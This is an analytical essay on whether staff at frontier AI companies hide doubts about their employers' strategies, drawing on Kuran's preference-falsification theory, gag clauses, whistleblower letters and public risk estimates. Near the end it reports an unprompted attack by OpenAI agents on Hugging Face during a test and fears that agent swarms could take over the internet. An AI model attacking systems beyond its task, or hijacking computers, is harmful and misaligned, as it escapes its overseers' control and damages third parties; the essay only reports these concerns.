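# Preference falsification among AI laboratory staff: the gap between public and private views

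## What preference falsification is, and what pressures act on laboratory staff

Preference falsification is publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private preference because of perceived social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term in *Chameleon voters and public choice* (1987) and built a general theory on it in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. Kuran mostly studied revolutions, communism and caste, but one can also ask whether preference falsification occurs among staff at the few companies that build the most advanced AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Outsiders rely on what these staff say about their employers' plans, since few other people have seen the systems up close. How much outsiders should rely on these statements depends partly on whether staff would say the same things anonymously.

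A hypothetical engineer at one of these companies defends her employer's plan to build the strongest models before less careful companies do. She does this on a conference panel. At dinner that evening, she tells friends she doubts the plan will work, because a lead of a few months gives the company too little time.

### Kuran's definitions

Kuran's 1987 article defines a private preference as the one a person would express in a secret ballot. His 1995 book defines it a little more broadly, as "what he would express in the absence of social pressures" (quoted in Econlib's *The prevalence of preference falsification*). A public preference is the one the person conveys to others, and preference falsification is choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. The secret-ballot definition is more useful for laboratory staff because it is possible to question them anonymously,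 but not to remove every social pressure that has shaped their views.

For groups, Kuran distinguishes private opinion, the distribution of private preferences, from public opinion, the distribution of public preferences. (Everyday usage doesn't make this distinction, and people call both a confidential poll and a show of hands "public opinion".) Suppose 60 of 100 engineers would vote against the company's plan in a secret ballot, but only 10 of them say so under their own names and the other 50 publicly endorse it. Private opinion is then 60 to 40 against the plan, while public opinion is 90 to 10 in favour. The main result of the 1987 article was that a policy few people privately want can have strong public support.

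Knowledge falsification usually accompanies preference falsification. An engineer who says on a panel that she backs the plan will soon have to say why, and a convincing answer needs facts and arguments. So she cites safety tests that she privately considers weak, or leaves out the result that worries her. For laboratory staff, this may matter more than the falsified preference itself. Reviewing Kuran's 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies* in The New Republic, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein complained that the word "preferences" lumps together desires, emotions and beliefs about facts. The engineer's doubt is mostly a belief about facts. She wants the safe outcome her employer says it wants, but disagrees about whether the plan leads to it.

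### What a person gains and loses by speaking

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, set out the choice as a sum. Place every possible position on a line from 0 to 1. Let *x* be the person's private preference and *y* the one she declares. She picks the *y* that makes the following as large as possible:

V = R(*y*) + N(*y* | *x*)

R is the return to reputation, the rewards and punishments that others give a person for declaring *y*. N is the return to integrity, which falls as *y* moves further from *x*. In the 1995 book, Kuran calls N expressive utility, the value to a person of speaking truthfully. He also names a third return, intrinsic utility, which she gets from the outcome itself.

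Because N falls as a person's public position moves further from their private view, someone who detests a plan loses more by praising it than someone with mild misgivings does. Kuran used this to explain why the Shah of Iran's keenest private supporters stayed with him longest as his regime collapsed. If the same holds in an AI company, staff with mild doubts are more likely to support a plan publicly than staff who detest it, and the dissent that reaches the newspapers comes disproportionately from people with strong objections. R rises with the number of people who publicly take the same side, so a few people switching can set off many more. *Now out of Never* explains the sudden revolutions of 1989 this way.

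Some invented numbers illustrate how the three returns combine for the engineer. She cares a great deal about the plan and would value a change of course at 1,000 units. One critical remark on a panel raises the chance of that change by perhaps one in ten thousand, so the remark is worth 0.1 units to her through its effect on the plan. Approval from managers and colleagues is worth 20 units if she defends the plan, 10 if she declines the invitation, and nothing if she criticises the plan. Speaking truthfully is worth a further 8 units to her, while staying away is worth 5 because she avoids saying anything false.

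| What she does | Outcome | Reputation | Truthfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defends the plan | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Declines the panel | 0 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Criticises the plan | 0.1 | 0 | 8 | 8.1 |

So she defends the plan, even though she values its replacement at fifty times the approval she gets for defending it. The outcome matters to her far more than anything else at stake, but it has almost no effect on what she says because her remark barely changes the chance of a replacement. Criticism would be worthwhile only if the remark raised that chance by 1.2 percentage points, 120 times what she assumes. Kuran leaves the outcome out of his 1989 calculation altogether for this reason. At dinner, where nobody from work is listening, her reputational payoff is close to zero whatever she says, so the 8 units she assigns to truthfulness are enough to make her criticize the plan.

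In the table, a fairly small change would be enough to turn her false endorsement into silence. If colleagues hardly noticed her absence, declining would keep 16 units of approval instead of 10, and staying away would score 21 against 20 for endorsing the plan. Whether a company's doubters praise the plan or say nothing may depend on something as ordinary as how hard it is to turn down a panel invitation.

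Leaving the outcome out is less safe for small groups than for the whole countries Kuran had in mind. Even within a country, he gave some people more weight than others; a lieutenant stationed in the capital, for example, counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, pointed out that people in smaller groups know their speeches and votes may well be decisive. Parts of an AI company are small groups. Suppose the same engineer is in a meeting of eight people who will decide whether to release a model, and her objection raises the chance of a change by five percentage points. The outcome column now holds 50 units, and she objects even if her reputation suffers the full damage. Kuran's account therefore predicts that the same person will speak candidly in some small meetings and falsify her preferences in some public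 settings, so evidence that staff argue freely inside the company does not establish how they talk outside it.

Rasmusen also questioned whether people reliably benefit from expressing their true views. Many people have no wish to express themselves, and some who want to stand out will say whatever others are not saying. Sunstein made a similar point about people who enjoy defying convention and count a damaged reputation as a benefit. Both objections are reasons not to assume that every dissenter is sincere. An engineer who builds a following by attacking her employer also gains in reputation, though with a different audience from colleagues who conform.

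### Telling falsification from its lookalikes

The basic test for preference falsification is whether a person would say something different if no one could trace the statement to them. Someone who gives the same answer on a public panel as she would in an untraceable ballot is not falsifying her preferences, even if the answer is convenient for her employer.

Anonymity would also lead a self-censor to speak more freely, so distinguishing self-censorship from preference falsification requires checking what the person has already said. A self-censor withholds her view, while a falsifier states a contrary one. An engineer who sits on the panel and talks only about hiring leaves outsiders without evidence of her view of the plan, whereas one who praises the plan despite her private view gives them false evidence, which is harder to allow for.

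Confidentiality concerns information more than opinion. Staff know things about unreleased models that they have promised not to disclose. If an engineer would keep such a secret even in an untraceable message, because she gave her word or thinks publication would be dangerous, social pressure is not the reason for her silence. If she stays silent only because she fears a lawsuit, her silence is ordinary self-censorship.

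People also change their minds. Perhaps the engineer doubted the plan in March, saw new test results in June, and defends it in October. She may even have changed her mind because her colleagues believe in the plan. Rasmusen's example is a supper party in a Korean restaurant that lets one person choose the dishes: the others conform because they trust that person's judgement above their own. A junior engineer who defers to senior researchers in this way is sincere, and a secret ballot would show it. (A harder case is the person who praises a plan for so long that she comes to believe the praise.)

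In the academic literature, preference falsification is most often confused with pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most of the others privately think. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, distinguish the two with the standard example of student drinking. Students overestimate how much other students drink, and many drink more than they would like as a result. Few ever say that heavy drinking is good, so most are wrong about their peers without misstating their own views. Unlike falsification, which is an individual act, pluralistic ignorance is a condition of a group. The two often occur together. If 50 engineers praise a plan they doubt, each may conclude that she is nearly alone in doubting it. But a company could also have widespread pluralistic ignorance without any falsification, for instance if its staff never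 discuss strategy and assume that everyone else is content.

Ross and Wang treat "private" as an idealisation. In practice people have several audiences, and a preference falsifier expresses contradictory preferences to different ones. The engineer's friends at dinner are one audience. If they work in AI safety and think poorly of companies that race, expressing doubt earns their approval, and the dinner remark could be the falsified one. Sunstein's review adds that what people say in public sometimes reflects what they think right on reflection, and that what they say in private may be something they would not stand by. The defence the engineer prepared for a panel might be a considered judgement, and the doubt over dinner might come from tiredness. The attribution test handles both possibilities if it removes every audience, including friends. A leaked message does not pass that test merely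 because it was private.

A person's conduct doesn't settle what they privately think either. Economists often infer preferences from actions, but Kuran (1990) gave a counterexample in *Private and Public Preferences*. Someone who joins a riot against the government may not want to change the government, and may have joined only because staying on the sidelines seemed dangerous. Similarly, an engineer who stays in her job has shown only that she prefers staying to leaving. She might think the laboratory's plan is sound, or think it unsound but expect to do some good from inside, or need the salary to pay her mortgage.

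The test is hard to apply because the falsifier has to believe that nobody can identify her. Ross and Wang expect falsifiers to repeat the false preference to a questioner unless they think the questioner is one of their own.

### What staff are asked to defend, and what it costs to refuse

AI companies often cite three strategies when they explain their work. The first is for careful companies to build frontier models, the most capable of their time, on the grounds that somebody will build them anyway and it is better for careful companies to lead. The second is staged release, in which a company gives a new model to a small group of users, watches for misuse and accidents, and then widens access. The third is to follow company safety policies, in which a company commits to testing its models for dangerous abilities and to adding safeguards, or holding a model back, when test results reach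 certain levels.

An employee could doubt any of these. A lead may not last, or the effort to keep it may speed everyone up. Stages may be shortened when a competitor ships first. The company that writes a safety policy also interprets it and can amend it. Other employees may instead think the dangers are overblown and the safeguards a nuisance. The approved answer also changes. In September 2026 Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chairman, supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development, so an employee who says in public that the field should slow down now agrees with the chairman on that point.

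Money is the most obvious pressure on staff. Many hold equity in their employer and may lose unvested shares if they lose their jobs. But equity can also change what people privately want, which is not falsification. Someone who will grow rich if the plan succeeds may come to favour it even in a secret ballot. Ross and Wang classify this kind of gain as intrinsic utility. Their example is investors in alternative packaging, who profit from a turn against plastic whatever opinions they express. Anonymity can therefore expose praise that staff give insincerely to protect their equity, but not praise that is sincere because they hold it.

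Kuran's model most directly describes the pressure to keep one's standing among colleagues. He wrote that members of a movement give each other "camaraderie, social support, and a sense of importance". Many laboratory staff believe they are doing the most important work of their lives, and work with people who believe the same. Staff who express doubt publicly risk losing these benefits, even if no manager punishes them.

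Access to decisions is a different kind of pressure because losing it reduces a person's influence over the outcome. A known critic may stop getting invitations to the meeting of eight, the only place where her objection is worth 50 units. She can reasonably decide to praise the plan on stage to keep her seat. Her motive is public-spirited, but the praise is still falsified because she would vote against the plan in a secret ballot.

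Fear of helping rivals is a less clear case of preference falsification. An engineer may think her employer's plan is poor but a competitor's is worse, and expect the competitor to gain from anything she says. If she would still criticise the plan in an untraceable message, she mostly fears the reaction of the people around her. If she would stay silent even then, her silence comes from a judgement about consequences, not from social pressure.

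### The dispute over contracts at Google DeepMind

Contract terms are the easiest of these pressures to document, and in the autumn of 2026 they led to a public dispute at Google DeepMind. On 21 October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had just resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier that month, published the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. The disputed term is a non-disparagement clause, which bars criticism. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* calls it an "NDA", which usually means a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that protects information.

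*Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (IBTimes UK, drawing on reporting by The Washington Post) reports that current staff in Britain then checked their contracts and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984". On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that contracts for new hires no longer extend the ban beyond employment, though existing contracts did not change. Google also says it has "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", in a statement carried by NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. Paul (2026), in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*, quotes the company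 on its dedicated channels for concerns and its policies against retaliation.

The clause may be partly void under section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, which cancels any term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. Such a disclosure must contain information that the worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and that tends to show a crime, a breach of law, a danger to health and safety or a similar failure. The section helps workers who have evidence of a specific wrong, but it probably does much less for the engineer at dinner, who has no wrongdoing to disclose and merely thinks the strategy will fail.

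Even an unenforceable clause can keep people quiet. "The reason is to basically intimidate people," one employee said, in a remark Wilkins (2026) also reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. This fits Kuran's theory, in which perceived pressure is what counts. If the engineer thinks she would lose 500 units in a legal fight and puts the chance of one at 2 per cent, her expected loss is 10 units, more than the 8 she gains by speaking truthfully.

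The dispute is good evidence that some staff feel pressure when they speak to the outside world, but weaker evidence of falsification. The clause forbids criticism but does not require praise, so it naturally leads to self-censorship. The complaints also centre on military contracts and on warnings about risk in general, and no report describes a staff member endorsing one of the three strategies while privately rejecting it. Staff evidently did not fear each other, since dozens of people discussed the clause inside the company, where colleagues could presumably see who was posting, and some criticised it openly.

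Liguori told the BBC that colleagues were afraid for their careers. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* quotes her as saying, "You feel you are being watched, you can't speak." Her farewell letter, which Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026) prints in Italian, describes pressure at work to deny who she was or confine it to her private life, which she thought no job was worth. In Kuran's terms, she places a very high value on truthfulness. That is why she left and spoke, but it also makes her unlike the colleagues whose silence she describes, so her account of their fear is second-hand. The two current employees who talked to The Washington Post are more direct sources. They insisted on anonymity and then criticised their employer, which is roughly the attribution test applied to two people.

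## The view that staff hide their doubts

Some critics of the AI companies think that many staff are in the same position as the engineer at dinner. On this view, outsiders who go by public statements will underestimate how much staff doubt their employers' plans. The argument runs as follows:

1. Many staff privately think the risk from advanced AI is grave.
2. They back or tolerate a strategy that they would not choose themselves.
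3. They say less about this in public than in private.
4. They hold back because of social pressure.
5. So what staff say in public understates their doubt.

Silence can mislead outsiders whatever causes it, so the conclusion doesn't strictly depend on the claim about pressure. But without pressure, the gap between public and private views would not be preference falsification, and outsiders could learn what staff think by asking them.

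### The accusation of lying

*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, a 2023 essay by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour ("Gabe"), states this view most bluntly. Leahy and Alfour ran Conjecture, a London AI company, and wanted all work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most tasks a person can, to stop. They had discussed this with safety researchers, investors and politicians, too many of whom told them that a stop would be best but was impossible, so they promoted something more modest. These people kept quiet about the stop because they thought that if they sounded extreme, nobody would listen to their modest proposal, and they took care never to say anything outright false.

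Leahy and Alfour call this lying, because it "predictably leads people to believe false things". Their main example is the responsible scaling policy, an early kind of company safety policy. They write that many safety researchers loudly endorsed these policies while privately believing that AGI progress should already have stopped. Other people then told Leahy and Alfour that the two were in a minority even among those who worry about AI. Each person who stayed quiet made it harder for the next to speak, as Kuran's model would predict.

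The essay offers little evidence about laboratory staff. It is mostly aimed at the wider community of safety researchers and funders. Leahy and Alfour claim that many company leaders privately favour a stop and won't say so because it would hurt their ability to race, but they name none of these leaders. They were also campaigning for a stop, so they may have mistaken polite agreement for conviction.

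### Private alarm about the risk

Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI, collected more direct evidence of what staff think. The US State Department commissioned it to assess the risks of AI, paying $250,000 according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024). *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) presents the resulting plan, which took thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people.

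Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic were among those interviewed, and TIME published some of what they said in confidence. One said their laboratory took a "lax approach to safety" and did not want to slow its work on more powerful systems. Another worried that their employer expected AGI soon but still had no adequate means of containing it. Many technical staff privately judged that their laboratories' security would not withstand a sustained attempt by a skilled attacker to steal the models. The interviewers also asked experts at the laboratories for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4 to 20 per cent, according to the American broadcaster KRDO. The interviewers described these estimates as informal, according to The Business Standard's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans*.

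The figure of 200 includes cloud providers, safety organisations, security experts and officials from three governments. The executive summary mentions only "formal and informal contacts" at the laboratories, without saying how many. Gladstone also chose whom to talk to. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, explained in GZERO's *Avoiding extinction* that the team knew who the field's main contributors were and had already spoken to many of them personally. He said they also sought out sceptics and met people from executive, policy, safety and capabilities teams. That is a sensible way to discover which worries exist, but it can't show how common they are. If Gladstone heard from 20 worried people at a laboratory of 400, those 20 might be all the worried people there or only 20 of 300, and the quotations would read the same.

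The interviews were also less anonymous than an untraceable ballot, because the authors knew who was talking. Harris described Gladstone to TIME as a "clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their employers would avoid catastrophe. People with such doubts had a reason to seek him out, and he was a sympathetic listener.

A defender of the argument can answer that people other than Gladstone's contacts also give grave estimates. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 per cent, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). This makes it more believable that many of his staff are alarmed too. But it also weakens the case that they are hiding their alarm, because an engineer who shares her chief executive's published estimate has little reason to hide it. Harris and colleagues themselves write that executives and staff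 "have publicly acknowledged these dangers". Staff are more likely to hide their opinion of the plan than their opinion of the risk, if they hide anything.

### A strategy they would not choose

An employee who is alarmed about the risk from AI doesn't necessarily doubt her employer's plan. She can put the risk at 20 per cent and still sincerely support it. She may even support the plan because the risk is high, if she thinks a less careful company would otherwise lead.

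Some former staff came to reject the strategy. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI research engineer, told the US Senate that he resigned because he "lost faith" that AI companies would make responsible decisions about AGI by themselves. The replies to Leahy and Alfour are more informative about people who still support company safety policies. The two had singled out Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop responsible scaling policies, as "the loudest silence". Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views, which he had just published in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. There he argued that sufficiently good policies of this kind could dramatically reduce risk. He added that a lasting, global and enforced pause that covered hardware would reduce it further, but would be costly and politically difficult.

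Others went further. *We're not ready*, whose author was helping to get such policies adopted and is married to Anthropic's president, says the world would pause now if it were all up to him. One person who replied to Leahy and Alfour volunteered that if he had a button to stop all AGI progress for 50 years, he would press it.

These statements support the claim that people back strategies they would not choose in an ideal world, but they don't show that anyone misstated a preference. A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the situation to wanting a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigning for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. Doing this is dishonest only if the campaigner denies wanting $20.

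The result of the secret ballot therefore depends on the question. The engineer might vote for every company in the world to stop, but against her own employer stopping alone, because she expects rivals to carry on. She can sincerely defend her employer's plan on a panel while wishing that every company would stop. To show preference falsification, one would have to find staff who would vote against the plan even when they take the behaviour of rivals and governments as given. Leahy and Alfour offer no evidence of such staff.

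One commenter made a good reply on their behalf. People who push for a second-best policy could also say what they would ideally like. If hundreds of people mention only the compromise, both politicians and the people themselves may conclude that nobody wants more. That would be pluralistic ignorance, though not preference falsification.

### Saying less in public

Eli Tyre, in a reply to *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, described how people working on AI policy talk to governments. He had recently interviewed several of them while evaluating a grant. In his view, many argue for regulation by citing the danger that someone will use AI to design a biological weapon, although they worry more about AI systems taking over. They do believe in the first danger, and it sounds more respectable. Tyre counted this as lying only if someone gave a reassuring answer when asked directly. He also suspected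 that established policy advisers press newcomers to avoid extreme-sounding claims. He had heard second-hand that one person in Washington lost standing for speaking openly about takeover. His account concerns self-censorship among policy advisers, who face a different audience from engineers.

The clearest sign that laboratory staff hold back is that some withhold their names when they raise concerns publicly. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to let current and former employees raise concerns about risk. Among other things, they asked the companies to support "a culture of open criticism" and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes fail, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports. Of the thirteen signatories, seven gave their names and six, all from OpenAI, signed anonymously.

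| Signatories | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current employees | 1 | 4 |
| Former employees | 6 | 2 |

Four of the five current employees who signed the letter withheld their names, compared with two of the eight former employees. The exception was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. These numbers are tiny, and the letter is about the freedom to warn, so someone could sign it and still think her employer's strategy is the best available.

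The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders who raise concerns, has counted disclosures that staff and others made anonymously through journalists. Its *Anonymous Sources* lists 16 related to AI safety between March 2025 and February 2026, out of 30 anonymous cases that the group selected and tracked. By comparison, AIWI documents six named cases across nearly a decade. It reviewed more than 70 cases in all, using news reports and other public material, and published 22. AIWI did not ask the companies to corroborate any of the cases, and it did not explain in its announcement why it chose these over the others.

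The sixteen are news stories, each with between one source and more than 30. Seven concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. (AIWI's announcement gives OpenAI six and xAI five, which doesn't match its own list.) Some of the stories depend little on laboratory staff. One drew on federal employees and others who knew how officials were using xAI's chatbot, Grok, to monitor government workers, and another on a former Pentagon contracting official. Many of the rest concern particular products or business troubles, such as delays to OpenAI's data centres.

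In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company had cut safety tests of its leading models from months to days. This is the disclosure most closely related to the strategies that staff defend, because company safety policies depend on such tests. A tester who publicly praised those policies while believing the tests had been cut this much would be engaged in knowledge falsification, but AIWI does not identify anyone who did so. In the sixteen cases, insiders used anonymity to reveal things their employers would rather keep quiet, but rarely to say that they reject the overall plan.

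One commenter objected that he isn't a liar for not telling people he takes iron supplements once a week, even though they believe something false about him as a result. Alfour answered such objections in a follow-up essay, *On lies and liars*. He calls any communication a lie if it predictably leaves people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes, and he holds public statements about human extinction to a stricter standard than small talk. His definition even covers an honest newcomer who joins a dishonest group, accepts its well-rehearsed answers to her worries, and then repeats them sincerely.

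Like the junior engineer who defers to senior researchers, that newcomer is not falsifying her preferences. Alfour's advice on private conversations also weakens some of the evidence for his own side. He warns readers not to trust a friend at a laboratory who says promising things over a drink but never repeats them publicly, because people who tailor their message to each audience also do so in private. Staff who confide doubts to a worried interviewer may be doing the same.

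### Pressure as the cause

OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, and Daniel Kokotajlo declined when he left in 2024. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the vested equity he risked losing by refusing at nearly $2 million, about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. AIWI also cites a forum post according to which such agreements had bound more than 500 former employees for life. This matters more to outsiders than a gag on current staff would, because outsiders might reasonably expect people to speak freely once they leave. They could have taken the silence of hundreds of former employees as a sign of contentment.

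Current staff have subtler reasons for silence. Harris told TIME that many of those who shared concerns with Gladstone expected to lose their influence over future decisions if they went public. Leahy and Alfour call the same motive "lying for personal gain". The same pressure leads the engineer to protect her seat in the meeting of eight. Speaking anonymously is also risky. In February 2026 The Information reported, citing a single unnamed source, that OpenAI had built a version of ChatGPT to trace leaks by comparing news articles with internal messages and documents.

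Some of the legal pressure has eased since 2024. After an outcry over the exit agreements, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism. By July 2025 it was the only frontier company that had published its whistleblowing policy, according to *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025). California then passed SB 53, which AIWI describes as the first US state law with protections for AI whistleblowers, and members of Congress have proposed a federal bill. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the act, either to the authorities or within the company. Like the British rules on protected disclosures, it does little for someone who merely disagrees with the company's strategy.

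People can also say less in public for reasons other than pressure. In a later online discussion, *Safety researchers should take public stance*, one participant said he had stated a view many times in conversation but didn't think he had ever written it out. Another supported a moratorium in principle but did little to promote one in 2025 because he saw too little political will. Neither seemed afraid of anyone. The public record would look the same whether staff were frightened, busy, or doubtful that anyone would act on their opinion.

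One way to distinguish staff who hide their views from those who have simply never stated them is to ask them directly, under their own names. Those who have never stated a view will usually do so, while a falsifier will repeat the approved one. Leahy and Alfour tried a version of this, challenging readers who privately favoured a stop to say so publicly. Some soon did, apparently with little reluctance. But the people with most to lose were the least likely to respond, and Leahy and Alfour report that most of those they confront in person "just fumble". A few staff wait until they leave to speak plainly. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives" when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

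## The view that staff mean what they say

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied within two hours that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent. He was still an Anthropic employee and wrote under his own name. His reply fits the rival view that laboratory staff say in public more or less what they think.

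### Alarm with names attached

Other current staff expressed similar fears. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic. He wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, and that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected more posts from the same few days. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI had no estimate of the chance of extinction but found the pace of development "frankly terrifying". Drake Thomas of Anthropic denied that any of these warnings were marketing and said he would give up his equity for a 1 per cent better chance of survival.

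People at the top say similar things. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that Amodei was warning of civilisation-scale damage. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September. According to Axios, he wrote that if companies build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without better alignment, he expects humanity to permanently lose control of it, and that most people could then die.

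Also in September, the non-profit Palisade Research published *From Inside*, a series of filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, a figure he called ridiculously high. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared it to a coin toss. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* highlights how Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, answered the suspicion that such talk is advertising. She said viewers should certainly distrust her, because the laboratory pays her.

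The series can't show how common these opinions are. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say. Safety teams are over-represented, and Palisade had published only 12 of its 22 interviews. The one person from Anthropic is Jeffrey Ladish, who left in 2022 and later launched Palisade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The probability estimates are also imprecise. Axios explains that inside a laboratory, a 10 per cent chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

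Still, several employees clearly felt able to tell millions of strangers that the AI industry might kill them. It is harder to tell whether staff are equally sincere when they support their employer's plan, as the engineer does on her panel.

### People who accept the plan take the job

An engineer who thinks it reckless to build frontier models is unlikely to apply to a company that builds them. Suppose 400 of 1,000 qualified engineers think a company's plan is sound and 600 do not. Half of the supporters apply but only one in twenty of the doubters, and the company hires everyone who applies. It then employs 200 supporters and 30 doubters. A secret ballot and a show of hands would both come out 87 per cent in favour, with no pressure on anyone. If doubters are also quicker to leave, the figure rises further.

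In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) offers some evidence of this. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down what swayed them. The AI blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees a weakness in this evidence. Anthropic looks for people who fit its culture, so a candidate who wants the job has a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not she cares about them. Her interview answers are also not anonymous. What a recruit tells a company she has already rejected is somewhat better evidence because she wants nothing from it, although she would be speaking at her new chief executive's request.

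The founders are a more convincing case. In an interview with Mounk, *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, the writer recalls that DeepMind's two scientific founders met at a lecture on safety. The early discussions about OpenAI were about being safer than DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not safe enough. People who start a company to act on a belief probably hold it. But these groups cannot all have been right about whose company was the safest. Selection can fill rival laboratories with sincere people whose beliefs contradict each other. So an outsider who learns that 87 per cent of a workforce believes in the plan learns something about who works there but very little about whether the plan will succeed.

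If selection explained everything, people would leave soon after they stopped believing, and would sound much the same before and after leaving. Ladish's career may fit that pattern. Coxon's fits less well, since he spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic before he announced that neither was acting responsibly. David Robinson's also fits less well. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, reports that Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and called the industry's path unacceptable in the week he resigned. Both men may have changed their minds only at the end, but if they doubted earlier and said nothing, they were censoring themselves.

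### Backing a race one would rather stop

The engineer backs her own company as a second-best option but wishes that every company would stop. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent if her company stays out and its rivals carry on. She puts it at 17 per cent if her company competes, because she thinks it is more careful than whoever would take its place, and at 8 per cent if all the companies slow down together. With these estimates, she can sincerely defend competing and also sign a petition for a coordinated slowdown.

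Whether she is falsifying anything depends on what she claims for her company. The table covers only cases where she says what she does because of what her colleagues and managers would think.

| Her private view | Her public statement | Is it falsified? |
|---|---|---|
| Competing cuts the risk from 20 to 17 per cent | We should compete, but I'd rather everyone slowed down | No |
| Competing cuts the risk from 20 to 17 per cent | We should compete | No, but she is censoring her wish for a slowdown |
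| Competing cuts the risk from 20 to 17 per cent | With us in the lead, the risk is under 5 per cent | Yes, she overstates the benefit |
| Competing leaves the risk at 20 per cent or raises it | We should compete because it makes everyone safer | Yes, she claims a benefit she does not believe in |

The most common temptation is probably to overstate the benefit, since few audiences would like a company that told them there was a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe.

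The engineer's support also depends on a difference of three percentage points, and nobody can estimate these risks that precisely. If she holds equity or likes her colleagues, a slight bias in one guess would be enough to move her from opposing the plan to sincerely supporting it.

Her calculation also leaves out how competing affects the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a slowdown is impossible while her company races, but dropping out would create a 25 per cent chance of one. The risk from dropping out is then a quarter of 8 per cent plus three quarters of 20 per cent, or 17 per cent, the same as the risk from competing. If the chance of a slowdown were higher than 25 per cent, she should want her company to stop. Irving seems to think along these lines. According to Smartmania, he told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem and that they could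 stop unilaterally.

Nanda's reason for staying at Google DeepMind sounds like the engineer's, but it only concerns whether one safety researcher should keep his job. He says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk, and that the companies won't stop building these systems just because he goes. He could believe this and still think the world would be better off if Google had never entered the race, so outsiders should not take his reason for staying as a claim that the company reduces the risk.

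### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Amodei does make the claim about the whole company. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that AI companies must slow how fast they make their models more capable. He gives two reasons. AI has been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test without being asked to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He adds that milder incidents have happened at Anthropic.

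Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not want to halt training, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he rejects any slowdown that lets China overtake the United States. He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weaker models of the time, but that an extra year or two of safety work now could greatly reduce the risk.

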